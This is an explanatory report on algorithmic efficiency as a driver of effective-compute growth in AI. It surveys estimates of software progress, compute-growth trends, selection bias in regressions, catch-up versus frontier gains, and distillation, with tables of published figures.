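# Algorithmic efficiency as a source of effective-compute growth after hardware scaling slows

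## Effective compute and the case for growth without more hardware

Algorithmic efficiency, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the amount of capability that developers get from a given amount of computation. It has risen quickly through the deep learning era, as has the amount of computation used, though the rise in computation is much more visible. Forecasters therefore usually split AI progress into hardware (more and faster chips) and software (better algorithms, data and training methods). The split matters because the two need not slow down together. More chips require factories, power stations and hundreds of billions of dollars, while a better training method, once found, runs on existing chips. Some forecasters infer that AI would keep improving quickly even if the supply of chips stopped growing. How soon very capable systems arrive, and how much a limit on hardware would delay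 them, depends a good deal on whether they are right.

### Training compute and scaling laws

A developer trains a language model by showing it text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, so that it predicts the text better. Every adjustment requires arithmetic, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as a multiplication, and training compute is the total FLOP a developer uses to train one model. According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that collects data on AI development, 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for two months at 30% of their peak speed perform on the order of 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

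If the training method stays the same, a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises, by a similar proportion for each tenfold increase. Researchers call such patterns scaling laws. The best known is the "Chinchilla" formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. Developers can use it to calculate the error from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, and to find the mix of the two that reaches a target error with the least compute.

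Prediction error measures usefulness only indirectly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, checked whether a more practical measure follows the same pattern. They compared training compute with time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. They used two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but hardly in training method. On logarithmic axes, the points lay close to straight lines with a common slope. This slope accounted for 91% of the variation within each family, and for 95% after the researchers corrected for models with an inefficient mix of data and parameters. They do not treat the result as decisive, because the lines flatten slightly at the top and the comparison covers only two families.

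### From training compute to effective compute

A software improvement reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. Suppose the 2025 recipe for training a model needs 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain exam score and the 2026 recipe needs 3 × 10²⁴. The compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's compute would have to rise to match the new one, is 3. A developer who uses the full 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the new recipe gets the model that the old recipe would have produced with 27 × 10²⁴. The run's effective compute is therefore 27 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain of current software over a stated older baseline. If the developer also multiplies its physical compute by five, to 45 × 10²⁴ FLOP, effective compute reaches 135 × 10²⁴, fifteen times the original 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

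Effective compute is A × C, where C is training compute and A is the software multiplier. Because the two multiply, their logarithmic growth rates add, so one can ask how much of the total growth would remain if C stopped growing.

Software progress here covers everything that lowers the compute needed for a given capability, including better data, which is why Epoch AI, in its guide to the subject, calls the common name "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer. Using a single multiplier means assuming that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Some innovations save a far larger proportion at large scale, and for those innovations A cannot be separated cleanly from C.

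### The argument in four premises

The case for fast progress without more hardware runs as follows.

1. Software efficiency rises several-fold a year.
2. The rise does not depend on growing compute. With the supply of chips flat, it would continue at much the same rate.
3. It advances the frontier, letting the best models do things that no model could do before, and does not only make existing capabilities cheaper.
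4. It is large enough to keep timelines short, where "timelines" are forecasts of when AI systems will match people at nearly all cognitive work, and "short" means years rather than decades.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress does not by itself show that growth in effective compute would continue without more hardware. Every estimate of that rate, whether 3× or 10× a year, comes from a period in which compute, research staff and budgets were all growing fast, so the premise that the rate is independent of compute is an extrapolation. It could fail because researchers need ever larger experiments to find improvements, because the improvements help mainly in ever larger training runs, or because the money that buys chips also pays the researchers. The frontier premise could fail even if the rate held up indefinitely. Reproducing last year's best model with a tenth of the compute is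 different from making a correspondingly large advance in this year's best model, and the usual measurements are much better at detecting the first. Whether the growth would be enough to reach the systems in the forecasts depends on how much more effective compute those systems need, which nobody knows.

### How fast compute is growing

"Compute growth" can refer to several quantities that grow at different rates. Training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown about 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November. Training costs have grown 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49× a year, according to the same dashboard. Multiplying these rates gives about 5.2× a year, so most of the increase in compute comes from higher spending and the rest from better chips.

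The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than training runs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. There are hints of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Developers compute with the total stock of chips, which these sales add to. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that this stock has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave 2.6× for the most recent year. This is about what one would expect, since a stock whose additions grow 2.5× a year eventually grows at that rate too.

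The leading laboratories are also using a growing share of the world's AI compute. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, according to the November figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Their share cannot keep rising indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the two companies together used 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the chip industry does. The 5× trend is also somewhat uncertain, because there is little public data on closed models after early 2025.

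### Why growth may slow

The most developed argument for a slowdown is that lead times, the delays between planning a model and putting it into use, grow with the size of the investment. Epoch AI reasons that investors will not commit trillions of dollars at once while returns are uncertain. They will scale up perhaps tenfold at a time, checking what the resulting products earn before each new step. Renting chips takes almost no time, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A data centre takes one to two years to build if it costs around $3 billion, and two to three years if it costs $10–30 billion. At around $300 billion, a new cutting-edge chip factory becomes necessary, which takes four to five years. Each tenfold increase therefore adds about a year to the lead time. On the old trend, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times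 move the date to about 2035.

This estimate is rough. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch says the added delay could be as short as four months for each tenfold step. The slowdown has not yet reached the leading laboratories. When Epoch made the forecast in 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about 2.2× a year, and the company's president has since testified that this spending would roughly triple in 2026, to $50 billion.

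Money is the most debated constraint. Capital expenditure on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and Epoch AI calculates that once the leading laboratories have absorbed the spare capacity, sustaining 4× growth would mean more than doubling that spending every year. It is less clear whether lenders are already near their limit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Much of that debt was cheap because Broadcom and Google had promised to cover part of any losses. By October, *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) was describing growing fear and exasperation among lenders.

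Power and buildings look less likely to limit hardware growth soon. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, forecast that more than 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity will come online in 2027, roughly as much as existed worldwide in 2024. They count over 24 gigawatts at 40 sites in an advanced stage of construction. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the data behind the forecast, but the half-finished buildings are hard evidence and point to an acceleration in 2027. They add that memory and logic chips could become the main constraint in 2027–28. Policy could also limit growth. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, covered the September 2026 appeals to moderate frontier development and pointed out that a coordinated slowdown would also ease financial pressure on the laboratories.

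### Three things called a plateau

"Compute stops growing" can describe very different situations. In the mildest, the stock of compute still grows each year, but by a factor of, say, 1.5 or 2 instead of the previous 2.6.

A harsher case is that developers stop increasing their annual purchases, so the stock's percentage growth falls each year. If the stock has just grown 2.6× in a year, the latest year's purchases make up about 62% of it, ignoring the retirement of old chips. If developers then add the same amount of computing power every year, the stock grows 1.6× in the first year, then 1.4×, 1.3× and 1.2×, reaching 3.5 times its original size after four years. If they instead hold spending constant while performance per dollar keeps improving at 1.49× a year, the stock grows 1.9×, 1.7×, 1.6× and 1.6×, reaching more than 8 times its original size, and annual growth eventually settles at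 1.49×. Continued growth of 2.6× a year would have made the stock 46 times as large after four years.

The most extreme of the three cases is a frozen stock, where new hardware only replaces what breaks. It is the cleanest test of the argument, but also the least likely case to come about through economics alone, because according to the figures, flat spending still buys years of growth in the stock.

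The largest training run can keep growing for a while even if the stock of hardware does not. A developer that had been giving its largest run 10% of its yearly compute could raise that share to 50%, which would continue the trend of 5× annual growth for one more year but leave less compute for experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI judged in its lead-time analysis that such reallocation could sustain 5× growth in training compute for one to two years after investment slowed.

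A developer can also train for longer, though there is less to gain. For a fixed release date, an earlier start gives the run more time but ties it to older chips and methods. If hardware and software together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L delivers effective compute in proportion to L·e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. With software improving 3× a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35×, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years. This agrees with Epoch AI's reported median of 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2. Runs have lengthened by 1.4× a year since 2020 and on that trend would reach the best length around May 2027. With a frozen stock of chips, only software improves, so the best length rises to 1/ln 3 years, or about eleven months. If software then improves 10× a year instead of 3×, the best length falls to about five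 months, because faster software progress reduces the gain from running longer.

### What would be left

If training compute grows 5× a year and software efficiency 3×, the central estimate in Epoch's work on run lengths, effective compute grows 15× a year. Once these reserves are gone and training compute stops growing, effective compute grows only 3× a year, assuming software progress continues at the same pace. Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, so the two rates are best compared by their logarithms. Log 3 divided by log 15 is 0.41, which means growth falls to about two-fifths of its old rate. A thousandfold increase in effective compute then takes a little over six years instead of two and a half.

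The share of growth that would survive a hardware freeze depends heavily on the rate of software progress. The best guess in Epoch AI's guide is 10× a year, including gains from post-training, the stages that follow initial text prediction. At that rate, about three-fifths of the old growth would survive. The guide's 80% interval is 2× to 50× a year, which gives a surviving share of 30% to 71%. The table also shows two milder slowdowns. In one, training compute grows only as fast as chip sales do now, and in the other it grows at close to the long-run rate under constant spending.

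| Yearly growth in training compute | Effective compute, software at 3× | Share of old log growth | Effective compute, software at 10× | Share of old log growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× (recent trend) | 15× | 100% | 50× | 100% |
| 2.5× | 7.5× | 74% | 25× | 82% |
| 1.5× | 4.5× | 56% | 15× | 69% |
| None (frozen) | 3× | 41% | 10× | 59% |

Every row below the top one depends on the disputed assumption that software progress keeps its pace when compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on the opposite assumption, that compute for experiments drives software progress. In their model, halving compute growth halves the growth of time horizons, and under a lasting freeze the 41% and the 59% would both decay towards zero.

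## How fast algorithms have improved, and how the rate is measured

Researchers infer figures such as 3× or 10× a year from released models. For each model, they collect a release date, an estimate of training compute and some measure of capability. They then work out how much capability improved over the years beyond what extra compute explains. One of the two main methods is to pick a level of capability and track the smallest amount of compute that reaches it over time. The other is to fit a single equation to all the models, with a term for time.

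### The least compute for a fixed capability

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI published the best-known early estimate in 2020. They retrained later open-source models to see how little compute each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into categories. The compute required had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of 1.7× a year. Efficiency had improved faster in machine translation, where a 2017 transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, a gain of almost 4× a year. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) still plots the 16-month rate as its historical curve, but that rate is a poor guide to language models today because it comes from one image task in the 2010s.

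The measured rate depends heavily on the performance target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied the same method at several levels of accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs. The compute requirement halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and every 5.4 months at 84%. At 88%, close to the record at the time, it halved every 20 days, which would amount to a gain of about 250,000× in a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains the difference. Early methods can reach an easy target with a modest amount of extra compute, so newer methods appear to save little. To reach a target near the current record, early methods might need almost unlimited compute, so nearly all the improvement is attributed to algorithms.

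Language models show a milder version of the same problem. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tracked the compute needed to match three well-known systems. That compute halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, every 5.9 months for GPT-2 and every 6.9 months for Gopher, equivalent to efficiency gains of 1.7×, 4.1× and 3.3× a year. Few later models both closely match one of these systems and have known training compute, so each estimate rests on few data points. Ho and colleagues used these estimates only to check the second method.

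### A scaling law with a time term

For their main estimate, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues started from the Chinchilla formula, in which a model's prediction error, or loss, depends on its number of parameters N and the amount of training text D. They added the release date Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

loss = E + (a / N^α) · e^(−α_year · (Y − Y₀)) + (b / D^β) · e^(−β_year · (Y − Y₀))

E is the error that no amount of scale removes, and a and b are constants. The exponents α and β set how quickly the loss falls as a developer adds parameters or data. The two terms with "year" in their names set how quickly the loss falls over time for a model of the same size trained on the same amount of text.

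This can be converted into a rate of software progress by calculating how much extra data would have reduced the loss as much as a year of waiting did. That factor is e^(β_year/β), and the equivalent for parameters is e^(α_year/α). Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add. The fitted values of α_year and α were 0.004 and 0.068, a ratio of 0.06, and those of β_year and β were 0.036 and 0.040, a ratio of 0.90. The ratios sum to 0.96, which gives e^0.96, or 2.6× a year. The study's headline figure is close to this, at 2.7× a year. It is a median over many refits to resampled data, and it means that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3× to 1.8× a year. The total is much more certain than the split between parameters and data, because refits that made one contribution larger made the other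 smaller. Neither contribution was statistically significant alone.

The researchers gathered data from about 200 papers and ran 25 evaluations themselves. They found more than 400 models with scores on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and the third the older Penn Treebank. For 231 of these models, released between 2012 and 2023, they had all the data the equation needs. They tried around 90 versions of the equation and tested how well each predicted the scores of models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

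An equation like this can separate the effect of better software from the effect of scale only if some models used an unusual amount of compute for their date. If every developer had used the same compute in a given year, and that amount had grown steadily, the date and the compute would carry the same information. In a discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* on the forum LessWrong, the researchers confirmed this and said that more such outliers would help a great deal. Training outliers on purpose has limited use, because techniques designed for large models often do worse than older methods at small scale.

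The study covers an earlier period of AI development. More than half of its models were not transformers, and it leaves out post-training. Its estimate of the transformer's compute-equivalent gain is 7.2×, with an interval from 3.3× to 45.7×, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the study's overall rate implies a total software gain of about 22,000×, while physical compute grew roughly a millionfold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warned that their data did not directly show a gain of that size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for less than 100× of it at small scale, using controlled experiments and a survey of the literature. The estimate has still remained influential. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a rate of 2–6× a year, based on a 2024 study.

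### Many benchmarks on one scale

Researchers who want a rate for recent models need a different measure of capability. Prediction error on Wikipedia text is far from what users care about, and most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, are too hard for early models and within a year or two too easy for later ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. It estimates all these values together by fitting the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models. On the resulting scale, the first GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

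They next assumed that capability equals k × ln(training compute) + q, where q is software quality. To find k, they looked at models that shared a training recipe and differed mainly in size. Three generations of Meta's Llama models qualified, with an average k of 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate q for every other model, and among the most capable models of each date it rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving a year's gain through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute, so the central estimate is 6× a year. That estimate depends a good deal on which Llama generation is used to find k. The first two give 5× and 4×, and Llama 3.1 gives 20×.

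The researchers also tried other methods on the same models. In one, they divided the capability scale into narrow bands and tracked the first model to reach each band, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The median rate of improvement across bands was 10× a year, with individual bands ranging from 2× to 400×. Two models released close together can badly distort a band's trend line. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with around a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over twelve months, that would be 5¹², or 244 million times a year.

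An ordinary least-squares regression of capability on compute and date gave 20×. When the researchers instead took k from the slope across all models, ignoring dates, the estimate for the capability frontier fell to 2.7×. They expected this estimate to be too low, because later models had both more compute and better software, and the slope attributes the gains from both to compute. Even so, reasonable people could report anything from about 3× to 20× from the same data.

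### Estimates since 2024

Whitfill and colleagues estimated software progress at about 3.5× a year from their comparison of training compute and time horizons. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It regresses scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, on training compute, release period and developer. Matching a late-period model with early-period methods would have taken 7.5 times the compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the software progress shared across developers was around 3.5× a year.

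The same regression estimates a 7.8× gain by the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, and no further gain after that. Some of the later progress may be missing because the study excludes reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Either way, a steady yearly rate is a simplification that short samples do not always support.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) combined four earlier estimates into a rate of 2.5× a year. Tadepalli gave half the weight to an estimate based on the falling price of running models and half to three studies of training, so the result mixes inference and training efficiency. One of the training studies counts only innovations whose benefit does not depend on scale. Its estimate is less than 1.1× a year, which pulls the average down. Epoch AI's guide gives a much higher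 best guess of 10× a year.

| Source | Method | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Scaling law with time term, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Slope within model families | 6× | 1–50× across families |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Least compute within capability bands | 10× | 2–400× across bands |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Least squares on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
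| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Slope across all models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5× | 2–40× (95%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Exam scores by period and developer | about 3.5× | none given |
| Tadepalli | Pool of four estimates | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× (95%) |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

Some of the intervals reflect statistical error within a single method, others reflect the spread between methods or subsets of data, and the last is one forecaster's judgement. Epoch AI later recalculated the oldest study's estimate with updated data, and the central figure stayed at about 3× but the 95% interval widened to 1.5–64×. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, quotes a range of 3× to 60×, based partly on work by Aaron Scher, whose median estimate was 16×.

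The rows are also less independent than they look. Anson Ho is the first author of two of the listed papers and wrote Epoch AI's guide, and several studies rely on Epoch AI's records of compute and benchmark scores. Any systematic error in those records would affect all the estimates based on them.

### Selection bias

The most damaging objection to the regressions is that developers may choose the size of their training runs based on how good their software is. The time term in such a regression represents the average software of a given year, but some developers have better software than others. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that these differences bias the estimate unless software quality is unrelated to the size of the run. The two are probably related, since a developer typically tests its methods in small experiments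 before deciding how much compute to use.

A small example shows how the error arises. Suppose a capability score rises by one point for every doubling of effective compute. Two developers each release a model every year, and one uses 16 times as much compute as the other. Both increase their compute 4× a year and improve their software 4× a year. If their software is equally good at any given date, the larger model leads by four points, because 16× is four doublings. From that gap, an analyst correctly infers one point per doubling. Scores rise by four points a year. Growth in compute explains two of those points, and the other two imply that software improved 4×.

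If the developer with the larger runs also has software that is twice as good, its lead grows to five points. The analyst cannot see the software and attributes all five points to the four doublings of compute, or 1.25 points per doubling. Compute then seems to explain 2.5 of the four points gained each year. The remaining 1.5 points correspond to 1.2 doublings, so the analyst reports software progress of 2.3× a year when it is actually 4×.

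If the developer with the smaller runs has the better software, the estimate is too high instead of too low. The larger model leads by only three points, so compute seems to add 0.75 points per doubling. That leaves 2.5 points a year to attribute to software, which is equivalent to 3.3 doublings of compute, or 10× a year. A twofold difference in software quality between two developers can move the estimate from 4× to either 2.3× or 10×.

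Whitfill estimated the size of the effect with simulations that used the actual dates and dataset sizes from the 2012–2023 study and set the true improvement in data efficiency at 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between software quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how widely software quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

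The note also makes a more worrying comparison between two estimates of the data exponent β. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give about 0.37, while the regression by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gave 0.04. The logarithmic rate of progress is β_year divided by β, so if the regression's β is nine times too small, its rate is about nine times too large. Correcting it would reduce progress from 2.7× a year to about 1.1× and lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years, which would defeat the case for fast software progress.

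There are good reasons to doubt that selection explains the whole gap. Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had noticed the discrepancy themselves and pointed out that most of their models used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range in which scaling laws with quite different exponents produce similar curves. Their preferred equation also drops the constant E, which tends to make the fitted exponent smaller, though they got similar exponents when they put it back.

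The direction of the bias is also unknown. The regressions would understate progress if the richest laboratories attract the best engineers, but would overstate it if developers with excellent software stop scaling once their models lead the market. The differences between developers are large enough for this to matter. Mertens and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and that Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently as they did. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Developers with smaller models tended to be more efficient, which would suggest that the regressions overstate progress, but the pattern was not statistically significant.

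The benchmark-stitching study partly avoids the problem because its main method takes k from models with the same recipe, where software quality cannot vary with size. It still arrives at 6× a year. The study's least-squares regression attributes 0.37 capability points a year to software and converts them into a 20× gain, which implies a k of about 0.12, well below the family average of 0.168. We would expect such a flat slope if better software went with smaller runs, and this would explain why least squares gives the highest figure in the table. The evidence is thin, since Llama 3.1 taken alone also has a k of 0.12. But on these numbers, selection raises the estimate from roughly 6× to 20× and does not explain the gap between 1.1× and 6×.

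### Missing compute, familiar tests and post-training

Leading developers rarely publish how much compute they use. For 16 models, many of them large and proprietary, Mertens and colleagues had to rely on a website's estimates of size and training data, though their main conclusions held when they excluded those models. Random errors in compute figures widen the uncertainty intervals and also make capability appear to rise less with compute than it does, so gains from compute are wrongly attributed to software in the regression. Compute is also undercounted when a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, because the usual figures include only the compute spent on the small model.

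Developers may also train models for the tests that researchers use to measure progress, which would make software seem to improve faster than it does for ordinary users. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks whose results the major laboratories publish with benchmarks whose results they do not. Models scored 0.12 capability points higher on the published ones, equal to two or three months of progress at the frontier's recent pace, but random splits of the benchmarks produced differences nearly as large. This suggests that the distortion is modest, though models may still have improved more on benchmarks of every sort than on messy real-world tasks.

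Changes in how people test models add smaller distortions. Language models predict text better when they can see more of the preceding text, and they can now take in much longer text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues roughly estimate that this alone could have reduced the measured error each year by 10–60% as much as algorithmic progress did. Longer inputs can count as a software improvement, but handling them is different from needing less compute for the same task.

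Post-training is the largest omission from these estimates, and leaving it out probably makes them too low. The 2012–2023 study excludes it by design. Later studies capture some of its benefits because they test finished models, but developers disclose too little about post-training compute for anyone to fit a trend. Anthropic's safety policy gives a figure of 3× a year for post-training alone, which the company calls an informal estimate and does not derive. Ho's best guess of 10× is higher than most of the fitted rates partly because it allows for post-training.

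### Several-fold a year, for unknown reasons

The evidence supports the argument's first premise, that software efficiency rises several-fold a year, reasonably well. Every central estimate in the table is at least 2.5×, on measures as different as Wikipedia text, exam questions and the length of software tasks. A simpler comparison, which needs no regression across developers, also supports the premise. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did years earlier, but does far better on MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this difference implies an efficiency gain of 2–5× a year, which would be hard to reconcile with a true rate near 1.1×. It remains unclear whether the rate is closer to 3× or 10×, and so far the choice of method has changed the estimate more than any new data has.

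None of this tests the second premise, that progress would continue if compute stopped growing, because the calendar date in these equations stands in for every input that grew over the same years. Suppose software efficiency improved 3× a year while compute grew 5× a year. Software might improve 3× a year regardless of compute, or its efficiency might rise in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.68, since 5^0.68 is about 3. Both explanations fit the past equally well, but if compute stopped growing, software would keep improving 3× a year under the first and stop improving under the second. The same ambiguity arises with any other input that grew steadily over the period.

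Historical data could distinguish the two readings only if software progress had at some point diverged from its inputs. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues checked whether the rate of progress had changed after each of several cutoff years between 2016 and 2020. Only the 2017 cutoff showed a pronounced difference, with faster progress afterwards, and they judged their data too weak to detect smaller changes. Physical training compute doubled roughly every six months through most of the period, so their sample includes no compute plateau.

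## Catching up cheaply versus advancing the frontier

Most estimates of software progress start from a capability that some model already has and track how much less compute later models need to reach it. This reduction in compute is catch-up progress. Frontier-advancing progress is software improvement that lets the best models do things no model could do before. Forecasters often use a single rate for both, but the two rates can differ greatly. If training compute stopped growing, only frontier-advancing progress would keep the best models improving.

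### One new method, two different gains

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and it scores a record 100 on some scale. With the same recipe, each tenfold increase in compute would add 10 points. A year later, another developer reaches 100 with a new recipe and only 10²⁵ FLOP. The catch-up gain is 10, the factor by which the new recipe reduces the compute needed to match the old record.

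Now suppose someone uses the new recipe with the full 10²⁶ FLOP. If it saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, the new model will score 110, as the old recipe would have with 10²⁷ FLOP. But it may score only 103. The old recipe gains 10 points from each tenfold increase in compute, so it would have needed 10^0.3 times as much compute, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, to gain those 3 points. The frontier gain is therefore only about 2, compared with a catch-up gain of 10.

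The gains differ in this way if the new recipe works partly by training on the old model's outputs. Those outputs help a small model reach 100 but do little to improve a model already at 100. The gains can also be larger at the frontier, since some methods save more compute in larger runs.

Catch-up gains are much easier to measure because both training runs took place. Measuring the frontier gain directly would require running the old recipe with more compute than anyone had ever used, so researchers have to extrapolate.

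If the largest possible run stays at 10²⁶ FLOP, catch-up progress of 10× a year cuts the compute needed for a 100-point model to 10²³ FLOP within three years. The record score depends on efficiency gains at the frontier, and over those three years it rises by 9 points if the gains are 2× a year and by 30 if they are 10×. Reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities would still be useful, since more people could build such models and developers could use the saved compute for research. But the saved compute raises the record only if that research finds a way to improve the best model.

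### Scher's estimate of 16× to 60× a year

The best-known high estimate of software progress is a catch-up rate. It comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's records and capability scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index averages ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index, Scher fitted a trend line to the least compute needed to reach that score, much as Ho, Denain and colleagues did for their capability bands.

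The data covered up to 80 models released between March 2023 and September 2025, but at most eight determined any one line. The twelve rates ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year, with a median of 16×. Scher's weighted average was 57×, rounded to 60× in the title. The average left out scores of 50 and above, where two models determined each line.

Without the line for a score of 45, the weighted average falls from 57× to about 25×. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach that score, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it a week later with about a tenth of the compute, although training had not become ten times as efficient in that week.

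One critic argued that the results came mainly from Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, because their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Anyone who then matched these models with ordinary methods would seem to have made a breakthrough. The critic suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with Grok and Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude and Gemini.

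Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell to 44×, but the median stayed at 16×. The lines for 30, 35 and 40 points, which neither model affects, gave 16× to 26×. The critic conceded the point but still thought the rates were too high, partly because developers increasingly train for benchmarks and partly because reasoning models make up for less training by using more compute on each answer. Their forecasts for the following year were close. Scher predicted 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×, and the critic predicted about 13×.

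The method is also sensitive to underestimates of a model's compute, because a model with too low an estimate will often set the line. Overestimates usually have no effect. An early version of Scher's analysis gave 200× a year because of a few underestimates.

A comparison over a longer period, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), gives a rate similar to Scher's median. The ECI combines benchmarks as Ho, Denain and colleagues did, and puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 using about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b scored 137 in August 2025 using 38 times less compute. That is a gain of 4.6× a year, ignoring the 11 extra points. Within the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, a tenfold increase in compute was worth 9 to 11 points, so the extra points represent roughly another factor of ten. Including them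 raises the rate to 11–14× a year. A catch-up rate above 10× a year is therefore plausible, though some of this gain comes from the extra compute that gpt-oss-20b uses on each answer.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Distillation, or training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", raises catch-up rates because researchers usually count only the student's compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, whose outputs DeepSeek used to train several smaller Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba. The table shows how much of R1's performance these models kept on AIME and MATH (mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Active parameters are those a model uses for each word or word fragment it processes.

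| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The apparent catch-up rate depends heavily on the test. Small models do nearly as well as the large one on MATH, but on GPQA the smallest model does little better than the 25% it would get by guessing. Epoch AI found that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed by several times on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH.

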